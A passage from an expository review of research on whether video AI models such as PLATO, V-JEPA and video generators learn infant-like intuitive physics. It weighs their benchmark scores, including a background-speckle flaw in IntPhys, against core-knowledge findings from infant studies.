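All the shapes in PLATO's tests had also appeared in its training. As a harder test, Piloto and colleagues used three of ADEPT's scenarios, with rabbits, bowling pins and a screen that swings upwards, without retraining the model. PLATO scored 97% on the long version of the overturn test, 79% on the short version and 77% on "block". The overturn scores are hard to interpret, since the GAN had also done well on that test without being given objects. "Block" is better evidence, because all three of the networks that were not given objects had scored at chance on it.

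PLATO averaged 75% over the five concepts when its predictor was trained on 50,000 videos, about 28 hours of footage, and more videos did not help. It became known for learning from very little video, but that figure leaves out much of its training. The encoder had already trained on images from all 300,000 videos, and the predictor went through its 50,000 videos more than 3,000 times, or about ten years of footage counting repeats. Piloto and colleagues say that the videos are too limited and artificial for a like-for-like comparison with an infant's experience.

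### Does PLATO support core knowledge?

Susan Hespos, who ran several of the infant experiments on containers and liquids, told Scientific American in *AI Learns What an Infant Knows about the Physical World* that babies are born with imperfect innate knowledge and develop it through experience, "just like this computer model". *Can a computer think like a baby?* (2022), a commentary she co-wrote, contrasts PLATO with systems that learn from scratch and do worse.

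PLATO and the flat models learned from the same videos, but only PLATO, which started with the scene divided into objects, acquired all five concepts. On this argument, a learner can pick up the physics from modest experience if it starts with objects and will struggle otherwise, so infants, who pick it up early, probably start with objects too.

This fits Spelke's argument that children cannot learn how objects behave before they can pick them out. It fits less well with her view that solidity and continuity are unlearned. PLATO had no built-in rule that objects are solid, but after training its prediction error rose when a block sank through the bottom of a container. Piloto and colleagues present PLATO as proof that visual learning is sufficient for some of these concepts, provided that the learner already divides the scene into objects. They say they did not intend it as a direct model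 of how children learn.

The most serious objection is that PLATO was given masks that were always right, because they came from the program that generated the videos. The masks also kept each object in the same place in the model's list, so PLATO did not have to work out that the ball coming out from behind the screen was the ball that had gone in. Working this out is a large part of object permanence. Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, say that the masks "side-stepped" the problem. The infants in Spelke's studies have to find the edges of objects for themselves, and at four months they still cannot do this for a partly hidden rod that does not move.

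Piloto and colleagues reply that masks alone give no benefit, as the untrained PLATO shows, and that in earlier work by Ronan Riochet and colleagues a network with masks but no separate objects also failed. These results suggest that the masks don't explain all of PLATO's lead. But the flat models received no masks, so PLATO had both a different design and more information, and the experiment cannot show how much of its lead came from each.

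Another objection is that the training scenes resembled the tests. PLATO never saw the test events, but it saw the same kinds of shapes, containers and curtains. Piloto and colleagues report informally that the gap between object-based and flat models was considerably smaller in preliminary work with training scenes much closer to the tests. The 2018 network, which did not represent objects separately, succeeded when its training scenes were close to its tests. Separate objects are therefore not necessary for surprise, but they seem to help a model apply what it has learned to scenes unlike those it was trained on.

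It is also risky to conclude much from the failure of two small networks trained on tiny, artificial videos. A larger or differently trained model might learn to track objects without a separate place to represent each one. V-JEPA, which has no such places, has since done well on tests of this kind.

### Models that find the objects themselves

After 2022, some researchers tried to remove the help that PLATO had. Traub and colleagues built Loci-Looped, which receives no masks. It has a fixed number of slots, and it learns to assign one object to each because this helps it predict the next frame. Each slot blends what the model sees with what it predicted:

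state = α × observed + (1 − α) × predicted

The model learns to set α for each object. When something hides the object, α should drop to zero, so that the model updates the slot using only its prediction. Training also penalises the model slightly for using its observations, which forces it to learn to predict even when the object is visible.

Traub and colleagues trained Loci-Looped on ADEPT's 1,000 videos. It followed an object all the way across the scene and behind the screen in about 97% of cases, but in 7% without the predicted part of the blend. In 11 videos where one of two objects never came back, the model's error rose when the object should have reappeared, and rose more clearly when the screen fell and revealed nothing.

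This weakens the objection that a model has to be told where the objects are, at least in very simple scenes. Traub and colleagues still gave the model a picture of the empty background, and the objects moved in straight lines at constant speed. The slots also build in the assumption that scenes consist of separate things. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) groups Loci-Looped with ADEPT and PLATO as models with permanence built in or trained for, rather than as general video models that acquire it without such help.

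Dai and colleagues addressed a different weakness, which is that PLATO predicts only forwards and did not consistently beat chance on videos that had to be explained in hindsight. For example, a ball that rolls behind a wall and comes back out on the same side may have been stopped by something hidden, so the event becomes surprising only when the wall lifts and nothing is there. Infants can use hidden causes to explain what they see. They accept the tall rabbit's trip past the window once they have seen that there are two rabbits. Dai and colleagues added a part that fills in hidden objects using both earlier and later frames. The extended model beat chance, though it was still weak on collisions and continuity. It still used PLATO's masks and also needed depth information.

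## Surprise tests on general video models

PLATO and Loci-Looped both represent each object separately. V-JEPA does not, and Meta developed it mainly to recognise activities in video, not to model physics. If V-JEPA predicts impossible events less accurately than possible ones, it has probably learned something about objects from ordinary footage, unless the two sets of test videos differ in some other way.

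### The test sets

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three existing sets of videos, called IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel.

Ronan Riochet and colleagues designed IntPhys, a set of simple computer-animated scenes, to test object permanence, continuity and shape constancy, the principle that objects do not change shape by themselves. Each scene has four videos. As in PLATO's tests, two are possible, and swapping their endings produces two impossible ones. For example, if one possible video has a single object behind a screen and the other has two, then one object becomes two in one impossible video, and two become one in the other. Riochet and colleagues also varied the objects and textures from scene to scene, and stored every frame as a separate image so that video compression would leave no traces.

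GRASP, by Serwan Jassim and colleagues, is also computer-animated but covers more principles, including solidity, support, gravity, inertia and collision. According to *Time-JEPA* (2026), it has 2,048 matched pairs, 128 for each of 16 kinds of event. Its designers meant models to judge one video at a time, and the pairs are less strictly matched than those in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks could sometimes score well on GRASP by responding to irrelevant features.

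For InfLevel, Luca Weihs, Baillargeon and others filmed real objects in a laboratory. Apart from the event, the two videos in a pair differ only in lighting. The set tests continuity, solidity and gravity. The solidity and gravity tests need an introductory clip, which may show, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. Without it, a viewer can't know whether an object dropped into the cup should stay there.

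### V-JEPA's scores

The study's main model was the largest version of V-JEPA, trained on about two million videos of activities, hand actions and tutorials. Each training clip had 16 frames and lasted up to three seconds, with large blocks of the picture hidden throughout. The model therefore learned to fill in hidden parts of a scene from what was happening around them, and never had to predict future frames.

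In the test it did have to. The program gave the model the first few frames of a 16-frame stretch, between two and ten of them, and measured the error of its prediction for the rest. It then moved two frames along and repeated this. Call the error e(t, C), where t is the frame at which the stretch begins and C is the number of frames the model sees, known as the context length. For IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues used the smallest error over all context lengths:

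s(t) = min over C of e(t, C)

E = average of s(t) over the video

They found that this removed some of the peaks in error that occurred when events were physically possible but unpredictable. For the other two sets, they tried each context length and kept the one that scored best for each principle.

V-JEPA's paired accuracy was 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A pixel-prediction model and two models that answer questions in text did only slightly better than untrained networks.

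The researchers compared the principles using five smaller V-JEPA networks, trained only on tutorials, and 20 untrained ones. The table gives their average paired accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Principle | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
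| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel | Continuity | 72.1 | 52.5 |

The untrained networks scored close to 50% on IntPhys but 54% to 58% on GRASP, so a GRASP score of 60% is only 2 to 6 points above what an untrained network gets.

The trained networks did not do reliably better than the untrained ones on solidity, collision or colour constancy in GRASP, or on solidity or gravity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures are not surprising, because V-JEPA sees only three or four seconds of video at a time and so could not use the introductory clip. When the researchers relabelled those videos as if every cup had a bottom, V-JEPA's scores rose considerably, but so did the untrained networks' scores, which suggests that the networks could get the answer from something other than physics.

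The GRASP failures are harder to explain away. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate is too low to capture a collision precisely, that objects seldom interact in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself. V-JEPA did well on gravity and support but showed no reliable expectations about solidity or collisions. Infants, by contrast, form their first expectations about solidity and collisions months before some of their expectations about gravity.

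### What the score depends on

Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA in several ways to find out which parts of its training mattered for the IntPhys score. How the program hid parts of the video made little difference. Hiding 90% of the picture in small random patches, instead of in large blocks, lowered the score by about five points, while the same change lowered scores on activity-recognition tests by about 20. Hiding the last quarter of every clip as well, which makes training more like the test, seemed to lower the score.

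The kind of video mattered more. Networks trained only on short clips of hand actions, such as uncovering or throwing something, scored almost at chance. Those trained on clips of activities such as kayaking did better, and those trained on tutorials did best. The tutorial collection contains 15 years of footage, but a network trained on only 128 hours of it, about as long as an infant is awake in two weeks, still scored over 70% on every IntPhys principle. However, this network went through its 128 hours roughly 2,000 times, because the researchers kept the total amount of training at the equivalent of 30 years of video.

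Larger networks tended to score higher, though one with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%. Other researchers who followed the same procedure did not find a steady benefit from size. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), the second-largest V-JEPA model scored higher than the largest on IntPhys (92.2% to 89.4%) but lower on GRASP (67% to 73%).

Choosing the best context length for each principle is a weakness of the method, as Garrido and colleagues acknowledge. The choice depends on knowing which principle an experiment tests, and nobody tells an infant that. Keeping the best of five settings also raises scores somewhat by luck. The researchers did the same for every method they compared, which makes the comparisons fairer but does not make the scores more accurate.

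They also tried a two-frame context for everything and report that V-JEPA's scores fell only slightly. Later results on IntPhys are consistent with this, as *Tracking Is Not Permanence* reports 84.2% for the newer V-JEPA 2 with a fixed context, compared with a published 87.2% for the best of several runs. GRASP scores seem to be more sensitive to context length. With a fixed context of two frames, *Time-JEPA* reports an average of 50.7% on GRASP for the original V-JEPA, which is chance. It also used a fixed frame rate and stretch of video, so context length may not explain the whole gap between 50.7% and 66%.

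### A flaw in IntPhys

V-JEPA's best results on IntPhys were better than people's. Garrido and colleagues also ran the model on the private part of the test, which has 3,600 videos per principle. Riochet's team had already given this part to people recruited online. In pairs where the break in continuity happened behind a screen, people chose wrongly 40% of the time and V-JEPA 0.2% of the time.

Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, found a likely reason. Computer-animated images contain a faint speckle, here one or two steps of brightness out of 255, and it differs between the two possible videos of an IntPhys scene. The makers created the impossible videos by swapping the endings of the possible ones, so the speckle in each impossible video changes all over the background at the cut.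 If the cut came while a screen hid the objects, the speckle changed seconds before the screen fell and revealed anything impossible.

To see how much this gave away, Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a simple program that finds the first frame where the two videos of a pair differ and picks the video whose still background changes more in that frame. The program has no information about objects or movement, but it was right in 99.8% of 6,480 pairs.

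They then repaired the videos. Wherever a pixel in the impossible video was within three brightness steps of the same pixel in the possible one, they copied one pixel over the other, so that the videos differed only in the physical event. The table gives the paired accuracy of three models before and after the repair. AVJ-WM is the researchers' own model, trained on video with sound to predict the next half-second.

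| IntPhys version | V-JEPA 2 | V-JEPA 2.1 | AVJ-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all pairs | 87.3 | 92.4 | 99.4 |
| Repaired, all pairs | 69.4 | 64.6 | 70.8 |
| Repaired, object permanence | 72.2 | 58.4 | 66.4 |
| Repaired, shape constancy | 52.6 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
| Repaired, continuity | 83.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

AVJ-WM's 70.8% was the highest score of any model they tested on the repaired videos. They did not retest the V-JEPA model that had scored 98%, so nobody knows how far its score would fall, but the two later versions in the table lost 18 and 28 points. Two other sizes of V-JEPA 2 had scored only 70% and 64% on the original videos, and the first lost 12 points while the second lost none. The retraining experiments are also in doubt, because Garrido and colleagues judged all of them by IntPhys scores. Some of the improvement they attributed to more video or larger networks may have come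 from better detection of speckle.

Untrained networks scored 51% on these videos despite the obvious clue because the speckle helps only a model that has learned to predict a still background well enough for a slight change to stand out. Comparing a model with untrained networks therefore rules out shortcuts that need no learning, but not ones that the model learns to notice.

### Whether V-JEPA makes core knowledge unnecessary

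The repaired test weakens, but does not eliminate, the evidence for Garrido and colleagues' claim that deep learning systems need no built-in core knowledge. V-JEPA 2 was right on 72% of the repaired object-permanence pairs and 83% of the continuity pairs, well above the 50% expected by chance. It has no physics engine and no components reserved for representing objects, so it must have learned whatever produces those scores.

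The claim is broader than the evidence, though. Within Spelke's object system, V-JEPA has done well only on continuity and object permanence. It did no better than untrained networks on solidity and contact, which are also part of that system.

V-JEPA also starts with some built-in structure. It cuts a clip into patches, each 16 pixels square and two frames deep, and gives the network every patch's position in space and time. Its training rewards the encoder for keeping what it can predict from the surroundings and dropping the rest. These choices are an inductive bias that probably helps it learn that things persist and move smoothly, but they aren't knowledge of objects. V-JEPA is therefore at most evidence against content nativism, not architectural nativism, as an account of what a machine needs.

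The training footage also matters. Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's success to the general method of predicting representations, but the same method scored almost at chance when the training videos showed only brief hand actions. People who film tutorials point the camera at the objects that matter and keep them in view.

It is also unclear whether the model has to predict representations instead of pixels. The pixel-predicting model in the study did poorly, but it was trained on different videos. Cosmos, a video-generation model, scored 85% on the original IntPhys.

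### IntPhys 2

A model that has learned how objects behave should also succeed in scenes that look more like the real world. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test to check this. Emmanuel Dupoux, who helped make the original IntPhys, also worked on this test and later on the study that found the speckle.

IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, made with software used for realistic video games. It covers object permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (the principle that objects keep their shape and structure). In every scene something goes out of view, usually for longer than in the older tests. In some scenes, the object goes out of view because the camera moves.

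Each scene again has four videos. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the two possible videos, it rolls straight on when the path is clear and changes course when a brick is in the way. The two impossible videos swap these movements, so a model cannot do well by finding one movement harder to predict than the other.

Three people rated each video separately. Their majority verdict was right for 96.4% of the main set and 92.4% of a final part whose answers the researchers keep secret. The models that predict video had the easier task of comparing the two videos in a pair. The table gives their accuracy on these pairs in per cent. For the main set, each figure is the best of about a dozen runs with different settings.

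| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, secret set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos (generates video) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

Bordes and colleagues suspect that an important reason for the low scores is that objects stay out of view for longer, since these models can use only a few seconds of video. The moving camera cannot be the main reason, because the models also did badly when it stayed still. Realistic scenery isn't the whole reason either, since V-JEPA got only 52% on the easy scenes with plain surroundings and brightly coloured shapes. It now seems likely that the original IntPhys scores were too high, which would make the drop smaller than it looks.

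### Results up to late 2026

Surprise scores on IntPhys 2 have hardly improved since. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested nine video models in November 2026, all of them scored between 47% and 54%, which is within the range that guessing usually gives on 506 pairs (45.7% to 54.3%). Training on children's head-camera footage did not help either, as Su and colleagues had found. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 56.3% with a model that converts a video's movements into a learned code and estimates how probable the resulting sequence is.

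On InfLevel, the newer models scored up to 81% on continuity, compared with 72% for Garrido and colleagues' smaller networks. Every model Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested still scored at chance on solidity and gravity. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* argues that gains on such tests need not reflect better memory for hidden objects.

A model's representations may contain more information about physics than its surprise score shows. Researchers can test for this with a probe, a simple readout trained on labelled examples of possible and impossible videos. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe accuracies between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2, with video generators doing about as well as V-JEPA 2. But a probe learns from examples what an impossible video looks like, so its success does not show that the model itself expected a different outcome. *How Do Video Foundation Models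 Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) also warns that a good probe score does not distinguish sensitivity to physics from a general ability to represent change over time.

The highest scores on IntPhys 2 now come from large commercial models that take in video and answer in words. GPT-6 Astra gets 77.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 74.6%, judging each video on its own as people do. These figures come from a dashboard of model results introduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. In Bordes and colleagues' 2025 study, the best model of this kind scored about 56%. The newer models are still almost 20 points behind people, but they show that the test is not out of reach for machines. Their scores don't show what a system can learn from video alone, because these models have also learned from enormous amounts of text, including explanations of physics.

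### What else raises the prediction error

Because lawful events can also raise a model's error, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, varied how an object moved separately from whether the movement was lawful. They animated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. For each, they made one video where the ball stopped at the height of the platform and another where it kept falling. The ball can lawfully stop only on the platform and keep falling only through the opening.

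They made 256 versions of this scene and showed V-JEPA 2 the first 12 of 48 frames. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both on the platform and over the opening. The result over the opening looks like knowledge of gravity, but the model also predicted a normal landing on the platform less accurately than a ball passing through the solid surface. Four-month-old infants, by contrast, look longer when a ball ends up beneath a shelf that should have stopped it.

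The simplest explanation is that V-JEPA 2 expects a falling ball to keep falling, whatever is underneath. This might also explain the odd pattern in GRASP. A model with that expectation would be surprised by objects that hang in the air, and so do well on support and gravity, but it would not be surprised by an object that falls through a floor. This is only a guess, because Hristov and colleagues tested a newer model than Garrido and colleagues did. A model with the same expectation would score exactly 50% on a test like IntPhys 2, where each movement is possible in one video and impossible in another.

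They also looked for a fixed level of error above which a video would count as impossible. The level that worked best on a separate set of scenes wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every normal landing on the platform. In other experiments, repeating a single frame for the whole length of a video tended to increase V-JEPA 2's error, although a still picture breaks no law of physics. Shifting all the colours of a video lowered the error.

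Comparing the platform with the opening does the same job for a video model as Baillargeon's control condition without the box did for infants.

### Surprise at the place and time of the violation

*Probing Where Surprise Happens*, by Yanbin Xu and Ming Bo Cai, tests whether a model's error increases where the violation can be seen. Xu and Cai compared the possible and impossible videos frame by frame, found the first moment at which the relevant object differed, and marked the patches that differed from then on. The local score counts only the error in those patches, and the global score counts the error in all patches.

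Their most detailed results are for a small V-JEPA that they trained on BabyView, about 868 hours of video from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. They used 150 pairs from PLATO's Physical Concepts dataset.

| | Global score right | Global score wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local score right | 47 | 24 | 71 |
| Local score wrong | 19 | 60 | 79 |
| Total | 66 | 84 | 150 |

The global score was therefore right for 66 of the 150 pairs, or 44%, and the local score for 71, or 47%. Random guessing would usually give between 42% and 58%, so neither score shows that the model had learned these principles. The table also shows that the two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 29%. In one of the 24 pairs that only the local score got right, the model's error rose at the violation, but larger errors elsewhere in the picture cancelled this out. In one of the 19 that only the global score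 got right, the error at the violation was lower in the impossible video, but higher error in the background outweighed this.

These counts come from an early stage of training, after 10,000 of 83,250 steps. The two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, about 59% at step 12,000, and about 89% at the end. Accuracy was still near 50% at the end. Even the finished model had processed only about 2.7 million clips, compared with about 276 million for the largest original V-JEPA, so its failure is weak evidence about what larger models can learn.

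Xu and Cai also scored larger models and one trained on SAYCam, another collection of children's head-camera video. On continuity, the SAYCam model scored about 80% on the global measure but only 54% on the local one, so most of its apparent success came from something other than the violation. The largest original V-JEPA scored about 68% on the global measure and 73% on the local one, so it more plausibly responds to the break in the object's path. All four models scored below 50% on inertia by both measures.

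The local score also has problems. In one IntPhys example, three of the four models made larger errors at the marked place in the possible video than in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest this was because an object was moving there only in the possible video. A patch of empty floor is easy to predict even when there should be a ball on it. The encoder also mixes information from the whole clip into each patch, so an error outside the marked area can still be a response to the violation. But a local score would ignore most of the background speckle that gave away the answers in IntPhys.

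## What video generators produce and what video-language models answer

A surprise score measures how well a model predicts an existing video. A video generator has to make a video, and a video-language model has to answer a question about one in words. If either gets the physics wrong, the error may come from generating the video or answering the question rather than from what the model expects. Psychologists face the same problem with infants who look longer when a hidden toy is missing but don't search for it.

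A physically correct video can also mislead, because most generators follow a text prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generator may draw a falling apple only because the prompt asked for one.

Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes random noise into a compressed video, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new video, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a prompt and often by a starting image.

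### Continuing a filmed event

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, compared generated videos with film of real events. They set up 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and filmed each one twice from three angles. Each generator received either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, and most also received a description that did not give away the outcome. The generators then produced the next five seconds.

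This test, called Physics-IQ, uses four measures. The simplest compares where things moved:

overlap = area with movement in both videos ÷ area with movement in either

One stricter version also measures when things moved, another also measures how much they moved, and the fourth measure compares the pixels. Motamed and colleagues combined the four into a score, scaled so that a second filming of the same event gets 100.

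The best of the eight generators scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0, yet its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. A language model shown a real and a generated video picked out Sora's only 55.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Motamed and colleagues concluded that realism and physical understanding are unrelated, but with eight generators, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been reliable. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots when prompted to keep the camera fixed, which has nothing to do with physics. Other errors were plainly physical, such as a candle that appeared from nowhere and caught fire in Runway Gen 3's video of a burning match about to touch water.

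Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, show how much the score depends on the prompts. They rewrote the prompts, removed irrelevant movement from the reference films, changed the scoring and tested six newer generators. With the new films and scoring, Sora 2 scored 15.7 on the old prompts and 26.5 on the new ones, largely because the camera moved less. The model was the same, so the difference of about 11 points cannot reflect what it had learned about physics. A single run of Sora 2 from October 2025 had scored 40.6 on the old prompts, so a commercial generator's score may soon be out of date.

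With the new prompts, all six generators scored between 25 and 35. Under the original rules, the best of them scored 35.4 from a single opening picture, compared with 22.8 for the best single-picture model in the 2025 study. Generators have improved, then, but still score far below 100. Some of that gap doesn't reflect physical errors, because a generator loses points for any outcome that differs from the film, even a physically possible one. Physics-IQ also covers liquids, light, heat and magnetism, so its overall score is a poor measure of object permanence or solidity.

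### Learning a law or copying an example

The internet videos used to train a generator may include something like the test. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training generators from scratch on simple simulated videos. Each video showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying through the air and falling. The networks received the first three frames and generated the rest, and a program measured the balls' speeds.

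When a rolling ball's speed and size were within the range used in training, one network's average error was as low as 0.012, barely above the measuring program's error of 0.010. Outside that range, the same network's error was 0.427. Larger networks and up to a hundred times as many videos did not reliably reduce the error outside the range.

The errors looked like copying from the training videos. After training only on very slow and very fast balls, a network made medium-speed balls speed up or slow down to match one group or the other. After training on fast balls that rolled in both directions, it sometimes made a slow ball turn round for no reason. Five-month-olds look longer when an inert box turns round in this way.

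In another experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests, the trained networks turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls when given the opening frames of a video. In similar experiments, the networks preserved colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. Infants, by contrast, use shape and size to tell objects apart months before they use colour. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but these networks had clearly not learned that objects keep their shape.

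Kang and colleagues conclude that more data and larger networks are not enough for a video generator to discover physical laws. But reproducing an unfamiliar speed exactly is a demanding test, and infants' expectations are rarely that precise. The networks also handled unfamiliar speeds when the training videos left out only a narrow range of speeds.

They did better at combining familiar things in new ways. Kang and colleagues made scenes in which a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object fell and collided. People judged 67% of a network's videos of new combinations physically wrong when it had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety, but the larger training set also had ten times as many videos. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) varied the number of combinations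 and the number of training images separately for generators of still images, and found that the number of combinations mattered more.

How a generator produces its frames may also matter. Kang and colleagues' networks drew all the frames of a video together. *ViDecide* (2026) compared this approach with drawing frames one at a time, using puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes into place. The training puzzles had at most three boxes. Generators that drew all the frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles, while those that drew them one at a time solved 32% to 51%. Puzzle rules are simpler than the laws of motion, but the result shows that a generator can learn something that works beyond the range of its training examples.

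*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) tested the effect of varied training on a larger scale. Its 150 tasks include mazes, visual patterns, and tests of object permanence and solidity based on core-knowledge research. A generator receives a picture and an instruction, and fixed rules score the video it makes. The best of the generators tested, which included Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, fell far short of people. Training an open model, Wan 2.2, on more of the examples improved its results even on kinds of task it had not trained on, but the gains levelled off well below human performance. The suite groups its physics tasks with tasks about numbers and symbols, so even the score for that group does not measure knowledge of objects alone.

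### Which of two videos is likelier

Researchers can also test a generator without asking it to draw anything. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, added the same noise to a possible and an impossible video and measured how well the generator identified the noise in each:

L(video) = average of (actual noise − predicted noise)²

A lower L means, roughly, that the generator gives the video a higher probability. A pair counts as correct if the possible video has the lower L. L is the closest counterpart to V-JEPA's surprise score, but the generator processes a noisy version of the whole video instead of predicting later frames from earlier ones.

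Yuan and colleagues tested 12 generators on 12 kinds of computer-animated scene. The table shows the four best generators' paired accuracy, converted from their error rates, for the five kinds of scene with solid objects and the average over all 12 kinds.

| Scene | Hunyuan | Wan 2.1 (14B) | CogVideoX 1.5 | LTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls collide | 67 | 58 | 38 | 63 |
| Ball drops | 48 | 43 | 50 | 42 |
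| Block slides | 75 | 38 | 48 | 65 |
| Pendulum swings | 78 | 87 | 68 | 32 |
| Pyramid impact | 50 | 57 | 74 | 81 |
| Average of all 12 scenes | 56 | 56 | 56 | 55 |

The averages are almost identical, but the generators did well on different scenes. None of the four did better than guessing on a dropped ball, one of the simplest events in the set. Some of the other scores are far below 50%, which means that the generator consistently gave the impossible video the higher probability. Yuan and colleagues suspect that impossible movements are sometimes easier to model. If so, some of the high scores may arise only because the possible movement was easier to model in those scenes. A balanced design like IntPhys 2's would remove this problem.

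Some evidence suggests that the measure captures more than this. People rated the physics of videos the generators had produced, and the resulting ranking agreed moderately with the ranking by L, with a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order. Generators that prefer possible videos therefore also tend somewhat to produce them. The scores had almost no relation to how attractive the generators' videos were. Larger generators, and those that process more frames at once, also tended to do better. Yuan and colleagues could not test closed models such as Veo, because the method requires access to the network's noise predictions.

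### What a generator encodes and what it draws

A generator that draws impossible events might still encode internally that they are impossible. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* tested this by running generators backwards, in 100 steps, from an existing video to the noise from which the generator would have produced it. The researchers then trained probes on the network's internal activity halfway through this process to label each video as possible or impossible.

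On IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes averaged 81% for the best generator, a small version of Wan, and 71% for V-JEPA 2. Probes that read only the compressed video scored 50%, so the difference became detectable to them only after the network had processed the video. When the researchers retraced the path in only 20 steps, they could still recover a good copy of the video, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%.

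The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less secure. The study used the original IntPhys, and a probe could learn to use the telltale speckle in those videos if the speckle survives compression. The much lower probe scores on IntPhys 2 are consistent with this. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* also found the opposite ranking, with V-JEPA ahead of the generators.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, looked for physical quantities inside three large video generators rather than testing plausibility. They simulated rolling, colliding and flying balls, gave the generators noisy versions of the videos, and trained probes to read the balls' motion from the generators' internal activity. The probes recovered speed, direction, momentum and the strength of gravity. They worked best on the 1% to 2% of the representation located around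 the ball, and in two of the three generators they still worked well when a drinks can replaced the ball. So these networks had learned to store information about a moving object at the object's location, although nobody had designed them to represent objects separately.

Much of this may not be expectation in the sense that matters for infants, because the network processes the whole noisy clip at once, including the end. In the collision videos, its activity for the frames before the impact already contained a good deal of information about the ball's speed afterwards. The network could have predicted that speed, or the information could have come from the later frames.

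The information affects what the generators draw in at least one respect. Kneifl and colleagues took cases where a generator would have drawn a ball rolling left and shifted the generator's internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with rolling right. In all three generators, this made some of the balls roll right. Prompting the generators to make the ball roll right worked less often, in 30% of cases for Wan and under 5% for the other two. Shifting the activity further towards "left" never made a ball roll right. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer other quantities this way.

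There are at least two explanations for the bad videos. One is that the generator contains the relevant information but doesn't use it, much as an infant may expect the toy to be under the cloth but be unable to organise a search. Experiments in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* offer some support for this. When the researchers disturbed one layer of the network at a time, disturbing early layers tended to reduce the generated video's plausibility most, as measured with the probes. But the probes worked best on later layers, so the information that is easiest to read may not be what the generator relies on to produce the video.

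Kneifl and colleagues raise the other explanation, that probes detect physical states and not physical laws. A network could represent how fast a ball is moving and where the wall is without representing that the wall will stop the ball. The generator would then lack the expectation itself, and better drawing would not help. I think this is the safer explanation for now, because detecting speed and gravity doesn't show whether the network represents what should happen next, and the plausibility probes learned to tell plausible events from implausible ones using labelled examples.

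### Answering questions about a video

A video-language model uses a vision encoder to turn frames into internal representations, then converts these into a form that its language model uses to write an answer. Kneifl and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mohamad Ballout, Serwan Jassim and Elia Bruni, which found that probes could tell possible from impossible events using the encoder's representations, but that this ability was lost in the conversion. This may partly explain why such models did little better than guessing on IntPhys 2 in 2025, since a model could answer wrongly even when its encoder had picked up the difference.

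Right answers are also hard to interpret, because a language model may know from text what usually happens. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether models rely on that knowledge or on the video. They use Piaget's conservation tasks, which test whether someone understands that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes, such as when someone pours water into a glass of a different shape or spreads out a row of coins. The researchers made 192 such videos and matched each with one in which the amount did change.

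The models saw between 3 and 16 frames and chose among three answers, so guessing would score 33.3%. The 112 models scored between about 20% and 69%, and most were only slightly above chance. Six people who answered a sample of the same questions scored 98%. Models that did better when the amount stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed, because many favoured the answer "the same" whatever the video showed. Eighty-two of the models got both answers in a matched pair right less than 10% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing and 0% for always answering "the same".

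Giving the models more frames did not help, and neither did giving them the frames that people had picked as most informative. They therefore probably did not fail only because they missed the crucial moment. Their bias towards answering "the same" also means that a test with only conservation events would be misleading, since a model could pass it without using the video.

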